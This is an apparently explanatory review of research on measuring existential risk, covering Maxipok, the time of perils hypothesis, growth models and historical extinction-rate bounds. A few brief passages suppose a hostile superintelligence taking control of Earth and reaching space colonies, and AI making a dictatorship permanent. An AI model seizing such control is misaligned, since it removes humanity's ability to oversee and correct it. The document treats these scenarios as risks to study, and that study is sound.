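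Ord was more intrigued by this objection than by the mistakes named in the paper's title, and wished Thorstad had developed it. The objection assumes that a high risk this century goes with a short future, though it doesn't require the risk to be constant across centuries. The error would be in the opposite direction if the technologies that threaten humanity this century could also make it safe later.

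### Actions whose effects last

Keys's example and Ord's reply are both compatible with Thorstad's premise that people today mostly influence nearby centuries. That premise is a good reason to report an action's effect on this century's risk, but a weaker reason to report it as a fraction of that risk. The reduction in percentage points, f × r, describes this century just as well and is a better guide to how much good the action does.

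Some actions are meant to make later centuries safer, and for them even f × r can be badly misleading. Surviving for a very long time requires many generations to keep risk low. Thorstad points out that if the target is a risk of one in a million per century and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, about a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk at all to make up for it. He doubts that people will cooperate on this scale. Keeping risk so low may require real sacrifices, each generation would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, most people are impatient and only somewhat altruistic, and nobody can punish a generation that has not yet been born.

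Ord, who praised this part of Thorstad's paper, has proposed a constitution for humanity that would commit each generation to a shrinking share of a fixed budget of risk. Suppose such a constitution left this century's risk at 1 in 6 but made the risk in each later century half that of the century before. Humanity would then have about a 70% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, compared with practically no chance if the risk stayed at 1 in 6 forever. The fraction removed from this century's risk would still be zero, because the constitution would lower the risk only in later centuries.

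## Measuring the share of the future's value that is saved

Ord's constitution for humanity would lower total risk, but other actions could make the future much better or worse without changing the risk of catastrophe in any century. For example, a treaty that made future governments more likely to respect their citizens' freedom might not change humanity's chance of survival. Some philosophers therefore think we should measure how much of the best achievable future an action saves, on average, instead of the probability of catastrophe.

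### What an existential catastrophe destroys

An existential catastrophe destroys most of humanity's potential, but there are several ways to understand that loss. Greaves begins with a definition based on what actually happens. An event is an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value, where the future's value is what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Under this definition, if a dictatorship took over the world, nobody could be sure at the time whether an existential catastrophe had occurred, because the regime might fall in ten years.

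The definition also has the odd consequence that helping someone across a road could be an existential catastrophe. The help can affect who meets whom and which children are born, and a long chain of accidents might lead from there to a permanent tyranny a century later. Greaves thinks this may be strange but harmless, since refusing to help could just as easily lead to tyranny.

Greaves prefers to define the catastrophe as a large, permanent loss of *expected* value. Helping someone across a road has no foreseeable effect on the distant future, so it doesn't qualify. A dictatorship that will probably last forever is a catastrophe from the day it takes power, even if it later collapses.

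Bostrom and Ord write about lost "potential" instead. If potential means the value of the best future still possible, almost nothing short of extinction destroys it. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing. Humanity's potential would be intact under this definition, because a wonderful future would still be possible. Potential could also mean how well things would go if humanity always acted for the best, but many feared catastrophes are bad because humanity won't act that way. Greaves concludes that a sensible definition in terms of potential amounts to one in terms of expected value.

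The choice of definition affects which projects count as reducing existential risk. Suppose that there is a 10% chance of the dictatorship Greaves describes, that living under it forever would be no better than extinction, and that overthrowing it would restore the future's full value. A project raises the chance of overthrowing it from 1% to 20%, but doesn't make the takeover any less likely.

| What counts as the catastrophe | Risk before the project | Risk after the project |
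|---|---|---|
| Actually losing most of the future's value | 9.9% | 8.0% |
| Losing over 90% of expected value | 10% | 0% |
| Losing over 50% of expected value | 10% | 10% |
| Losing the best possible future | 0% | 0% |

A takeover would destroy about 99% of the future's expected value without the project and about 78% with it. The project therefore eliminates the risk if "drastic" means a loss of more than 90%, but does not reduce it if "drastic" means a loss of more than 50%. The project's real benefit is the same in every row, an extra 1.9% chance of a free future.

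Without some cut-off for how much value must be lost, every small setback would be an existential catastrophe, but any cut-off produces anomalies. For example, if the cut-off is 50%, an action that leaves humanity with 51% of its expected value instead of 49% prevents an existential catastrophe, while one that leaves it with 99% instead of 51% does not, even though it does 24 times as much good. Greaves accepts that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague.

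Expected value also depends on which probabilities one uses. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities. But in the earlier case, where secret technology has made a dictatorship permanent, these can make discovering the truth count as an existential catastrophe in itself. Anyone who made the discovery less likely would then count as reducing existential risk.

Greaves avoids this by asking what the discovery would *cause*, rather than what it would be evidence for, since learning that a regime is unbreakable doesn't make it unbreakable. Using objective chances gives the same answer, because the regime was almost certain to last even before anyone found out. But that approach requires deciding whether the chances come from psychology, social science or some other level of explanation, which Greaves considers an unhelpful complication. On either approach, a project reduces the risk only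 if it weakens the regime's hold on power.

### A scale from catastrophe to a near-best future

One way to avoid the cut-off is to measure value directly, on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and a near-best future is worth 1. A basis point on this scale is one ten-thousandth of the difference in value between the two.

The philosopher William MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, uses a scale of this kind. For him, a future worth 1 is one at the 99.99th percentile of the futures he thinks might happen. He calls humanity's chance of avoiding a near-worthless future S, for surviving, and the average value of the futures in which it does so F, for flourishing. The expected value of the future is then approximately:

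S × F

Suppose there is a 10% risk of catastrophe and the surviving futures are worth 0.2 on average. The expected value is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Now compare two improvements:

- Cutting the risk to 9% gives 0.91 × 0.2 = 0.182, a gain of 0.002.
- Raising the average to 0.21 gives 0.9 × 0.21 = 0.189, a gain of 0.009.

Raising the average value of surviving futures by one percentage point does 4.5 times as much good as raising the chance of survival by one percentage point. This is because extra survival is worth only as much as the future that follows it, which here is a fifth of what it could be. Eliminating the risk completely would add 0.02 to the expected value, as much as raising the average from 0.2 to about 0.222.

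In the earlier essay *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposed that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that surviving futures are worth 10% as much as the best one. Eliminating the risk would gain 2% of the best future's value, while making every surviving future as good as the best would gain 72%, or 36 times as much. The ratio rises to 9,801 if survival is 99% likely and surviving futures are worth 1%, and falls to 1.9 if survival is 65% likely and they are worth 50%.

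These ratios are easy to misread because a percentage point of value is not a natural unit for measuring projects. In the worked example, going from 0.2 to 0.21 makes the surviving futures 5% better. If philosophers then discovered that the best future is ten times as good as they had thought, the average would fall to 0.02, and adding 0.01 would require making the surviving futures 50% better. The advantage of improving the future over reducing risk would rise from 4.5 to 45, although no project had become more effective.

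Proportional comparisons are more reliable because they don't depend on how valuable the best possible future would be. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9% is worth as much as making the surviving futures 1.1% more valuable, so a funder should ask which of those two changes is cheaper.

An average of 0.2 could also mean either that every surviving future is worth about 0.2, or that one in five is near-best and the rest are almost worthless. In the second case, the almost worthless futures are existential catastrophes too, so the true risk is 82%, not 10%. Raising the average to 0.21 would then mean lowering that risk by 0.9 percentage points, and a basis point of risk would equal a basis point of value.

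MacAskill leaves out q, the chance of later survival, because he assumes the projects he compares don't affect it. Leaving it out would undervalue better institutions if they also made later centuries safer.

MacAskill gives another reason to think that survival is worth less than the average value of the future suggests. A world that needs saving is probably badly run, and may have a poor future even if it survives. Suppose our world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 0.19, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 0.01. The average future is worth 0.10. But if a project actually prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is the badly run one, and the future it saves is worth only 0.019 on average. MacAskill admits that the correlation could go the other way. For example, if AI can become extremely capable with little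 computing power, the danger from AI and the value of the best futures might both be greater.

MacAskill thinks that if humanity went extinct, another species would more likely than not eventually develop a civilisation, which would make human extinction a smaller loss. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen considers this unlikely, because he doubts that evolution tends to produce a technological culture like ours.

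### The case against Maxipok

Bostrom proposed that anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He called this rule Maxipok. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues against it.

The argument begins by splitting an action's benefit in two. Let P be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. Then:

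gain = (new P − old P) × old K + new P × (new K − old K)

The first term comes from reducing existential risk, and the rest comes from making the surviving future better. Someone who follows Maxipok considers only P.

This can lead to a harmful choice. In the paper's example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but its authoritarian control would make the future permanently 5% worse. If K starts at 1, the government adds 0.01 by preventing extinction and subtracts 0.05 by worsening the future, a net loss of 0.04. A follower of Maxipok would still support the government, though it would be worthwhile only if the extinction risk exceeded 5%.

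Maxipok would be safe if actions could barely change K. The paper therefore examines an assumption called Dichotomy, that nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, whatever people do now. Bostrom himself wrote that existential risk is a less useful concept if plausible futures vary continuously in value. The paper considers three reasons for believing in Dichotomy:

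- **Convergence.** Any reasonably good civilisation might eventually discover what is valuable and pursue it. But an immortal dictator could learn what is valuable and not care, or could avoid hearing the arguments.
- **A ceiling on value.** A hundred billion happy people living in peace might already be close to the best possible outcome. Few people would give that up for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. But suffering doesn't seem to have a matching limit, so futures could still differ greatly in how bad they are.
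- **Extreme value at the top.** The best use of resources might produce over a thousand times as much value as almost any other likely use. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next. On the other hand, people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus. The paper leaves this question open.

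Even if the best use of resources is vastly better than the rest, different groups might divide space among themselves. If those pursuing the best use control 30% of the resources, the future is worth about 0.3. Raising their share to 31% would be valuable but hardly "drastic". Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy, because anyone who gives some weight to an all-or-nothing theory and some to a graded one will usually get a graded range of expected outcomes.

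MacAskill makes a related point in *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, a comment on a model of Ord's. The model defines the value of the future as its average value over time multiplied by its duration. MacAskill argues that humanity will plausibly either die out fairly soon or last for billions of years, so it makes sense to look only for drastic changes in duration. But the average value could be anything from the best possible to equally far below zero.

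Improvements short of preventing catastrophe matter here only if they last. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests two ways they might. Advanced AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, using backup copies to check that their goals hadn't changed. Star systems might also be so easy to defend that the first groups to settle them keep them forever. The paper concludes that people concerned with the long term should work on any problem that could change the future's expected value by at least 0.1%, whether or not it involves existential risk.

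### Reasons to keep counting catastrophes

On the forum page for *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the paper, a commenter objected that Bostrom offered Maxipok only as a rule of thumb. A rule of thumb only has to work better than the alternatives, so one bad result doesn't refute it. The commenter also defended a weaker form of Dichotomy, that perhaps most permanent changes that take humanity away from the best outcomes leave less than 10% of the value and so are existential catastrophes. People trying to prevent existential catastrophes would then already be working on most of the changes that matter. The world government example doesn't answer this, because it shows that Maxipok can fail but not how often.

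Another commenter thought that dividing up space might support Dichotomy. Suppose a thousand equal groups each have an independent 20% chance of putting their resources to the best use. Chance differences between groups would average out, so almost every surviving future would be worth between 0.16 and 0.24. The commenter inferred that the main task would be to avoid extinction before the division. But surviving futures could still be improved, even if they were all similar in value. If better values at the outset raised each group's chance to 21%, the average surviving future would be worth 0.21.

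A more practical argument for counting catastrophes is that people can agree on survival. One reader of *Against Maxipok* observed that the United States, China and Russia might all agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values should last forever. A participant made a similar point in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written debate hosted by Toby Tremlett (2025). A broad coalition makes extinction easier to prevent, but it leaves work on values more neglected.

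MacAskill thought the neglect mattered more. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million, and at that rate Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of everyone in the country dying. He didn't expect anyone to spend that much, but he saw no comparable demand for a better distant future. Tremlett and another participant doubted that a figure designed for ordinary safety decisions could be applied to the death of everyone in the country.

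The effects of extinction are also easier to forecast in one important respect, because extinction lasts. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, see no equally clear reason to expect better values or institutions to last. People have also been trying to change both for thousands of years, in many competing directions, so one more effort may achieve little. Greaves and Tarsney warn that estimates of what such work achieves rest on "squishy" subjective probabilities. They suggest it may be wise to start by assuming that any one choice hardly affects the long-term future, and to move only slightly from that assumption when the evidence is weak.

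Mogensen raised the same worry in Tremlett's symposium. MacAskill replied that an event making values or institutions permanent was quite a bit more likely this century than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much. Both relied mostly on judgement, though a great deal depends on which of them is right.

MacAskill thinks the best argument against his view is that improving the future is difficult. A single foundation can build bunkers or stockpile protective equipment, but rules for settling space or for the rights of digital minds would probably need international agreement. Such work might also take too many years to have an effect. He is somewhat encouraged that preventing engineered pandemics and AI takeover looked almost hopeless a decade ago, and he was sceptical about AI himself. That is a reason to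 find out what can be done, but it doesn't show that making the surviving futures 1.1% better takes fewer resources than removing a percentage point of risk.

### If the future might be worse than nothing

MacAskill's model assumes that the surviving futures have positive value on average. If their average value were −0.2 instead of 0.2, cutting the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% would lower the future's expected value from −0.180 to −0.182. Raising the average from −0.2 to −0.19, with extinction risk still at 10%, would increase expected value by 0.009, the same gain as when the average is positive.

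Greaves mentions two reasons someone might expect the future to be bad overall. Some people think preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness, and others think the harm humans do to animals outweighs the good in human lives. Some "person-affecting" views, which judge outcomes by how they affect particular people, may imply that extinction is not enormously bad. People who hold such a view could see little benefit in preventing extinction without thinking the future will be bad.

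The average value of surviving futures can be negative even if most of them are good. Suppose the best future is worth 1, a typical one 0.2, and the worst −1. A one-in-six chance of the worst future then cancels out the value of all the others. If the worst future is worth −10, a 2% chance is enough.

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives a more extreme case, in which value has a ceiling that one flourishing solar system nearly reaches, while suffering adds up without limit. The reachable universe contains about 10^22 star systems, so filling them all with misery could be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. Even a tiny chance of that would make survival bad in expectation. The paper uses this result to show that Maxipok can't be defended by assuming a ceiling on value.

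One commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubted that the future would contain vast numbers of lives not worth living, because people who would rather die could end their lives. The commenter made an exception for suffering that someone deliberately creates as a threat. The argument also doesn't cover farm animals, or prisoners whose captors keep them alive. A participant in *Discussion Thread*, part of a debate on the same forum, thought the value of a surviving future was positive "but not robustly so", and was more confident that improving the future would be good, if anyone could do it.

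These doubts apply most directly to reducing the risk of extinction. On Bostrom's definition, a future of permanent mass suffering is also an existential catastrophe, so replacing a 1% chance of extinction with a 1% chance of such a future would leave existential risk unchanged. Anyone who counted only extinctions would call this an improvement of 100 basis points. If the future of suffering were worth −1, the change would lower the future's expected value by 0.01, as much as removing a one-percentage-point chance of a near-best future would.

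## Whether the present danger is temporary

Removing a fraction f of this century's risk r lowers total risk by f × r × q, where q is the chance that humanity survives later centuries if it survives this one. The effect therefore depends on how dangerous later centuries are. Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe is 20% this century and an action removes a tenth of it. If the risk is also 20% in every later century, q is close to zero, and so is the reduction in total risk. Over a hundred centuries, the action raises humanity's chance of survival by about five in a trillion.

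If the risk is instead 20% in this century and the next two, and zero after that, then q is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The same action now raises the chance of surviving for ever from 51.2% to 52.48%, a gain of 1.28 percentage points. The action reduces this century's risk by the same amount in both cases, but its effect on total risk is over two billion times as large in the second.

The second case is a simple version of the time of perils hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many planets inventing the means to destroy themselves, with some learning to limit those technologies and others dying out.

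### The Ord-Adamczewski model

Thorstad studies these questions with a model he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. It assumes that each century humanity survives has the same value, v, that the risk r is the same in every century, and that nothing of value happens after a catastrophe.

Let W be the expected value of the future. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r. If it does, it gains v and then faces the same prospects again, which are worth W. So:

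W = (1 − r) × (v + W)

W = v × (1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth four times as much as one century if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

An action that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Surviving is worth v + W, which simplifies to v/r. The action is therefore worth:

f × r × v/r = f × v

In a more dangerous world there is more risk to remove but a shorter future to save, and here the two effects offset each other exactly. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even eliminating it is worth only one extra century.

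This undermines any argument that rests on minuscule reductions in risk. If ten billion people are alive throughout the century, v is a trillion years of life, and removing a trillionth of the risk is worth one year of one person's life. But removing 1% of the risk is worth ten billion years of life, and a donor who can save a year of life for $100 elsewhere should be willing to pay up to $1 trillion for it. Thorstad accepts that work on existential risk could be quite valuable, but denies that this model makes it astronomically valuable.

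### Pessimism about risk

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that, across a range of assumptions, a high estimate of existential risk either leaves the case for reducing it no stronger or weakens it, although people often assume the opposite. He takes 20% per century as the pessimist's estimate and changes the simple model in several ways to see whether any of them strengthens the case.

Measuring the reduction in percentage points weakens the pessimist's case further, because the same reduction is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing a tenth of a percentage point from this century's risk is worth half a century if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 1/200 of a century if it is 20%.

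Making the reduction permanent helps less than one might expect. If the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth, to 18%, is worth five ninths of a century. A permanent cut of nine tenths, to 2%, is worth 45 centuries.

Later centuries could also be more valuable than this one, because more people might live in them and live better. Thorstad considers value that grows in proportion to the number of centuries, its square or its cube. Cubic growth might describe a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions at a fixed speed. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, measured in centuries like the present one:

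| Growth in value | Risk 20% per century | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | about 75 million |

Growth makes the reduction more valuable at every level of risk, but it raises the value far more for optimists than for pessimists, because optimists expect humanity to survive through more of that growth.

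In all of these cases, r is both the risk this century and the risk in every later century. The second role does all the damage to the pessimist's case. Thorstad therefore separates the two, with a risk of r for N perilous centuries and a lower risk for ever after. If W_safe is the value of the future once the danger has passed, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth:

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × W_safe

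The first part is the benefit during the perilous centuries, which is always less than f × v. The second part is the benefit of being more likely to reach safety, and it can be very large. With r at 20% and f at 10%, the action is worth this many centuries:

| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
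| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

(The paper's text gives 160 centuries for two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, but its formula and table both give 16.)

For a temporary danger to justify heavy spending on safety, the perilous period has to be short and the later risk has to be very low. Thorstad compares humanity to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only for the weekend and a long life probably follows, the person should spend heavily on safety. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would be wiser to enjoy the time left.

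If the perilous period is short, pessimism strengthens the case for action. If this is the only dangerous century, doubling the risk doubles the value of removing a tenth of it. With N dangerous centuries, the value that depends on reaching safety grows as the risk per century, r, rises to 1/N. With three dangerous centuries, for example, removing a tenth of this century's risk raises the chance of reaching safety nearly seven times as much at 20% risk per century as at 2%. Thorstad's conclusion about pessimism therefore depends on whether the time of perils hypothesis is true.

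### Existential security

Ord uses "existential security" to mean that existential risk is low and stays low. A constant risk of 1% per century wouldn't qualify, since humanity would last only another hundred centuries on average, about a twentieth of the time it has already survived. But if the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, the risks would never add up to more than 10%, and humanity would have a 90.5% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

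The same rate of decline helps much less if the risk starts higher. If this century's risk is 20%, humanity has a 12% chance of surviving for ever with that decline, and cutting this century's risk alone by a tenth would lower total risk by 0.3 percentage points. Ord's estimates are more hopeful. He puts total risk at about 1 in 2 and the risk this century at 1 in 6, which implies about a 60% chance of surviving all later centuries if humanity survives this one.

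Ord gives several reasons to expect existential risk to decline. Better institutions and a better understanding of the dangers would protect many centuries at once, so risk could fall even if effort stayed constant. The number of dangerous technologies to discover may also be limited, in which case no new ones would appear once humanity had learned to manage them all.

Whether learning to manage a technology removes its danger depends on the type of risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) follows Bostrom in distinguishing state risks from step risks, also called transition risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, lasts as long as humanity remains vulnerable to it, so it accumulates over time. A transition risk comes from a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI, and ends soon afterwards, so a 10% transition risk remains 10% however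 long humanity survives.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests that superintelligent AI would either cause an existential catastrophe or be able to prevent all later ones. If so, the time of perils might be very short. Thorstad leaves this argument aside because he thinks it raises questions about AI too difficult to settle in one paper. This is a large omission, since many pessimists think AI is a major source of the danger. However, an AI powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe could also make a dictatorship permanent.

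Sagan and Ord also hope that humanity will become wiser. Sagan thought the danger came from our having become "powerful without becoming commensurately wise", and Ord compares humanity to a young person who may grow more prudent, patient and united. Thorstad objects that neither explains why this should happen soon or how it would reduce risk so much. For example, a large nation may already contain about 5% of the world's people, so a government of all humanity would have at most twenty times as many people to protect, and twenty times as much reason to prevent catastrophe. But the pessimist may need risk to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Patience might do more, but Thorstad doubts that voters would support a government much more patient than they are.

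### Economic growth

Economists have proposed that economic growth could eventually reduce existential risk even if people don't become wiser. On one theory, pollution rises as a country industrialises, then falls once its people are rich enough to care more about a clean environment than about further consumption. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, argued that existential risk may follow a similar path, called a Kuznets curve. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so they should spend a larger share of their resources on safety.

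In Aschenbrenner's model, the risk at any time is:

risk = δ × C^ε × H^(−β)

C is the output of consumption goods, H is the output of safety measures, and δ, ε and β are constants. If ε is 1 and β is 2, doubling both outputs halves the risk. If ε is 2 and β is 1, doubling both outputs doubles the risk, and society has to shift more and more of its effort to safety. Aschenbrenner shows that if the benefit of extra consumption falls quickly enough and ε isn't much larger than β, the best use of resources still gives humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

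*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) added an argument that doesn't depend on wise policy. If a given level of technology carries a risk each year, humanity is safer if it spends fewer years at that level. For example, a risk of 0.2% a year adds up to 18% over a hundred years but only 9.5% over fifty. Faster progress in every field could therefore lower total risk by getting humanity through the dangerous period sooner, provided that more advanced technology is eventually safer. But faster progress could also raise the risk this century, so an action that reduces total risk might increase period risk.

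Transition risks weaken this argument. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a later version of the paper explains that running the same dangerous experiments sooner leaves their combined risk unchanged. But if doing twice as many experiments at once more than doubles the danger, faster growth raises transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in that version that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may be high. Stopping progress would leave humanity living indefinitely with whatever dangerous technologies it already had.

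Thorstad thinks Aschenbrenner's version is among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has three objections:

- Consumption drives the risk in that model, while pessimists mostly worry about AI and engineered pathogens, where the danger comes from technology itself.
- Safety technologies can be dangerous too. A system that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also deflect one towards it, and Ord thinks that developing one could do more harm than good.
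- The result assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety. Each country would prefer others to pay for protection that benefits everyone, and the people with most to lose haven't been born.

The later work largely answers the first objection, because it makes risk depend directly on the level of technology. The third objection remains the most serious. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that acceleration can increase risk when policy fails badly enough. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* added that fear of being conquered can lead countries to develop dangerous technologies however rich they become. If so, growth alone won't end the danger, but unity might reduce it by more than Thorstad's factor of twenty, because a united humanity would have no rivals to fear.

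### Settling space

Sagan, the astronomer Milan Ćirković and Elon Musk have all argued that humanity should settle other planets to protect itself. If ten self-sufficient planets each had an independent 10% chance of disaster in a century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be one in ten billion.

Thorstad agrees that settling other planets would protect humanity from most natural hazards, but these make up very little of Ord's estimate of total existential risk. The larger dangers may not be independent across planets. A hostile superintelligence that controlled the Earth could probably reach a colony on Mars, and so could people determined to spread a lethal pathogen.

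Settlements around distant stars would be safer, since no threat could reach them faster than light and they might have years to prepare. Thorstad replies that humanity won't have such settlements for many millennia. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has only about a 0.1% chance of surviving three millennia. Settling space could also create new dangers, including wars between settlements.

A larger population might make humanity harder or easier to destroy. Each additional group makes extinction less likely if a catastrophe has to wipe out every group separately. But if one person with the right weapon could kill everyone, each additional person is another potential attacker.

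### Twenty possible futures

In *Technical Report*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán calculated how much these assumptions matter. He combined four patterns of extinction risk with five patterns of growth in value, and worked in years instead of centuries so he could vary how long an action's effects last.

In one example, the risk is 0.22% a year for a century, which adds up to 20%, and 0.01% a year after that. Halving the risk for five years is then worth 28.6 years of a world like today's. For his main results, he used a much smaller reduction, 0.01% of the existing risk. He calls this one basis point, but when the risk is 0.22% a year, making that reduction for five years lowers the chance of extinction by only about a hundredth of a basis point.

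The table shows the value of that reduction when it lasts five years, again measured in years of today's world. "Logistic" value grows rapidly, then levels off at a ceiling.

| Pattern of risk | Constant value | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two perilous periods | 0.0073 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
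| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

Muñoz Morán counts a year of today's world as eight billion people living at 85% of full health. The same reduction is therefore worth anything from 3.4 million years of healthy life to about 370 trillion. If value is constant, a time of perils makes the reduction 18 times as valuable as constant risk does. With cubic growth, it makes it about 160,000 times as valuable. (His summary says cubic growth multiplies the value 11 million times under a time of perils, but his table gives about six million.)

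A second perilous period lowers the value by only about a fifth, so the hypothesis doesn't have to be exactly right. But declining risk isn't enough, because at the rate he chose, the results are close to those for constant risk.

How long the reduction lasts also matters. If there is a time of perils and the world's value stays constant, extending the reduction from five years to fifty makes it ten times as valuable. Extending it from fifty years to five hundred only slightly more than doubles its value, because most of the danger has passed by then. Muñoz Morán suspects that few actions reduce risk for more than fifty years, because politics and technology change and someone else might have done the same thing a few years later.

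### When the expected value is infinite

All twenty of Muñoz Morán's values are finite, even if the universe lasts forever. He proves that they must be when the risk settles at a level above zero and value grows no faster than in his examples. The chance of survival then keeps shrinking by a constant proportion, which eventually outweighs the growth in value.

Some readers objected that Muñoz Morán's result depends entirely on assuming a permanent minimum risk. His minimum in the time of perils is 0.01% a year, which gives humanity about a 10^-43 chance of lasting another million years. A civilisation that had already flourished for two million years would have the same chance of reaching three million. If the risk falls towards zero as in Ord's example, humanity has a 90.5% chance of lasting for ever, and the expected value is infinite even if value never grows. Muñoz Morán accepts that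 his proof doesn't cover this case.

Uncertainty about the minimum risk can have the same effect. If the long-run risk per century is equally likely to be 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%, the lowest level accounts for 90% of the future's expected value. If the risk is equally likely to be any number between zero and 1%, the expected value is infinite, even though the value at each level above zero is finite. Even a tiny probability of an infinitely valuable future also makes the expected value infinite.

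If the future could be infinitely valuable, projects could not be ranked by expected value, because any project that made such a future slightly more likely would have infinite expected value. Thorstad replies that humanity can reach only a finite amount of space, that people should hesitate to let tiny probabilities of enormous gains decide everything, and that nobody has settled how to make decisions involving infinite values. A physical limit would make the values finite, though they could still be enormous. Measuring reductions in total risk in percentage points avoids the problem, because removing 1.28 points is twice as much as removing 0.64 whether or not the future's value is finite.

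### Evidence for and against a time of perils

The hypothesis needs more evidence the further ahead one looks. Humanity has an even chance of surviving the nine centuries after this one if the risk averages about 7.4% per century, and of surviving the 999 centuries after this one if it averages about 0.07%. A pessimist who puts this century's risk at 20% could accept the first average on evidence of moderate improvement, but the second requires the risk to fall almost three-hundredfold and stay that low.

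A participant in the discussion of Thorstad's paper pointed out that engineers routinely reduce failure rates by even larger factors, for example in aircraft and computers. They usually learn from failures, but humanity can't learn from its own extinction. Still, a long record of preventing smaller disasters, such as laboratory leaks and regional epidemics, would be some evidence that humanity could prevent the largest ones.

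Dividing today's risk into state and transition risks would be more informative. If most of a 20% estimate comes from one transition that will be over within decades, the perilous period could be short. If most of it comes from knowledge that will always allow small groups to make lethal pathogens, the danger will last until defences become better than the weapons. It would therefore help to know whether the cost of detecting and blocking a new pathogen is falling faster than the cost of making one. Evidence that richer countries spend a growing share of their income on preventing catastrophes, and keep their safety agreements when rivalry intensifies, would support the economic argument. A steady supply of new technologies that each create a lasting danger would be evidence against a time of perils.

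A weaker argument comes from history. Humanity couldn't have survived this long if the risk had always been 20% per century, so pessimists already believe that it has risen sharply. Another participant argued that a later fall is no more surprising than a permanently higher level. But the hypothesis requires a fall that is soon, very large and lasting, which is much more specific than a fall at some point. Risk might also keep rising with technology, or rise and fall repeatedly.

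The same participant asked what someone who woke from a long sleep in the 41st century should expect, and doubted that the world would seem as dangerous as ours. But the sleeper could wake only if civilisation had survived, and that survival is evidence that the danger has ended. If the risk is 20% per century for three centuries, and then equally likely to vanish or to continue for ever, a survivor after twenty centuries could be about 98% confident that it had vanished. Someone deciding today what to do about this century's risk doesn't have that evidence, and should put the chance of surviving all later centuries, if we survive this one, at only 32%.

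## What past survival and physical models say about the starting level

*Homo sapiens* has survived asteroids, supervolcanoes and every other natural hazard for about 200,000 years. That record limits how high the natural extinction rate can be, and so how much risk any defence against natural hazards could remove.

Nobody can measure the rate of human extinction directly, since humanity has never gone extinct. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) instead ask how high the total rate could be without making humanity's survival implausibly lucky. Their method covers all hazards, whereas listing them and adding up the estimated chance that each would kill everyone could miss some that nobody has discovered.

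### The bound from 200,000 years

Suppose the yearly chance of natural extinction has always been m. The chance of surviving 200,000 years is then (1 − m)^200,000. To find the rate at which survival would have been a one-in-a-million fluke, we solve:

(1 − m)^200,000 = 0.000001

m = 0.000069, or about 1 in 14,000

If we set the chance of survival at 10% instead, the rate is about 1 in 87,000. Over a century, these two rates give extinction risks of 0.69% and 0.115%.

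A longer record gives a tighter bound. The table shows the risk per century at which humanity's survival would have had each of the two probabilities:

| Start of the record | Years survived | Survival a one-in-a-million chance | Survival a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 0.69% | 0.115% |
| Older fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 0.44% | 0.073% |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 0.23% | 0.039% |
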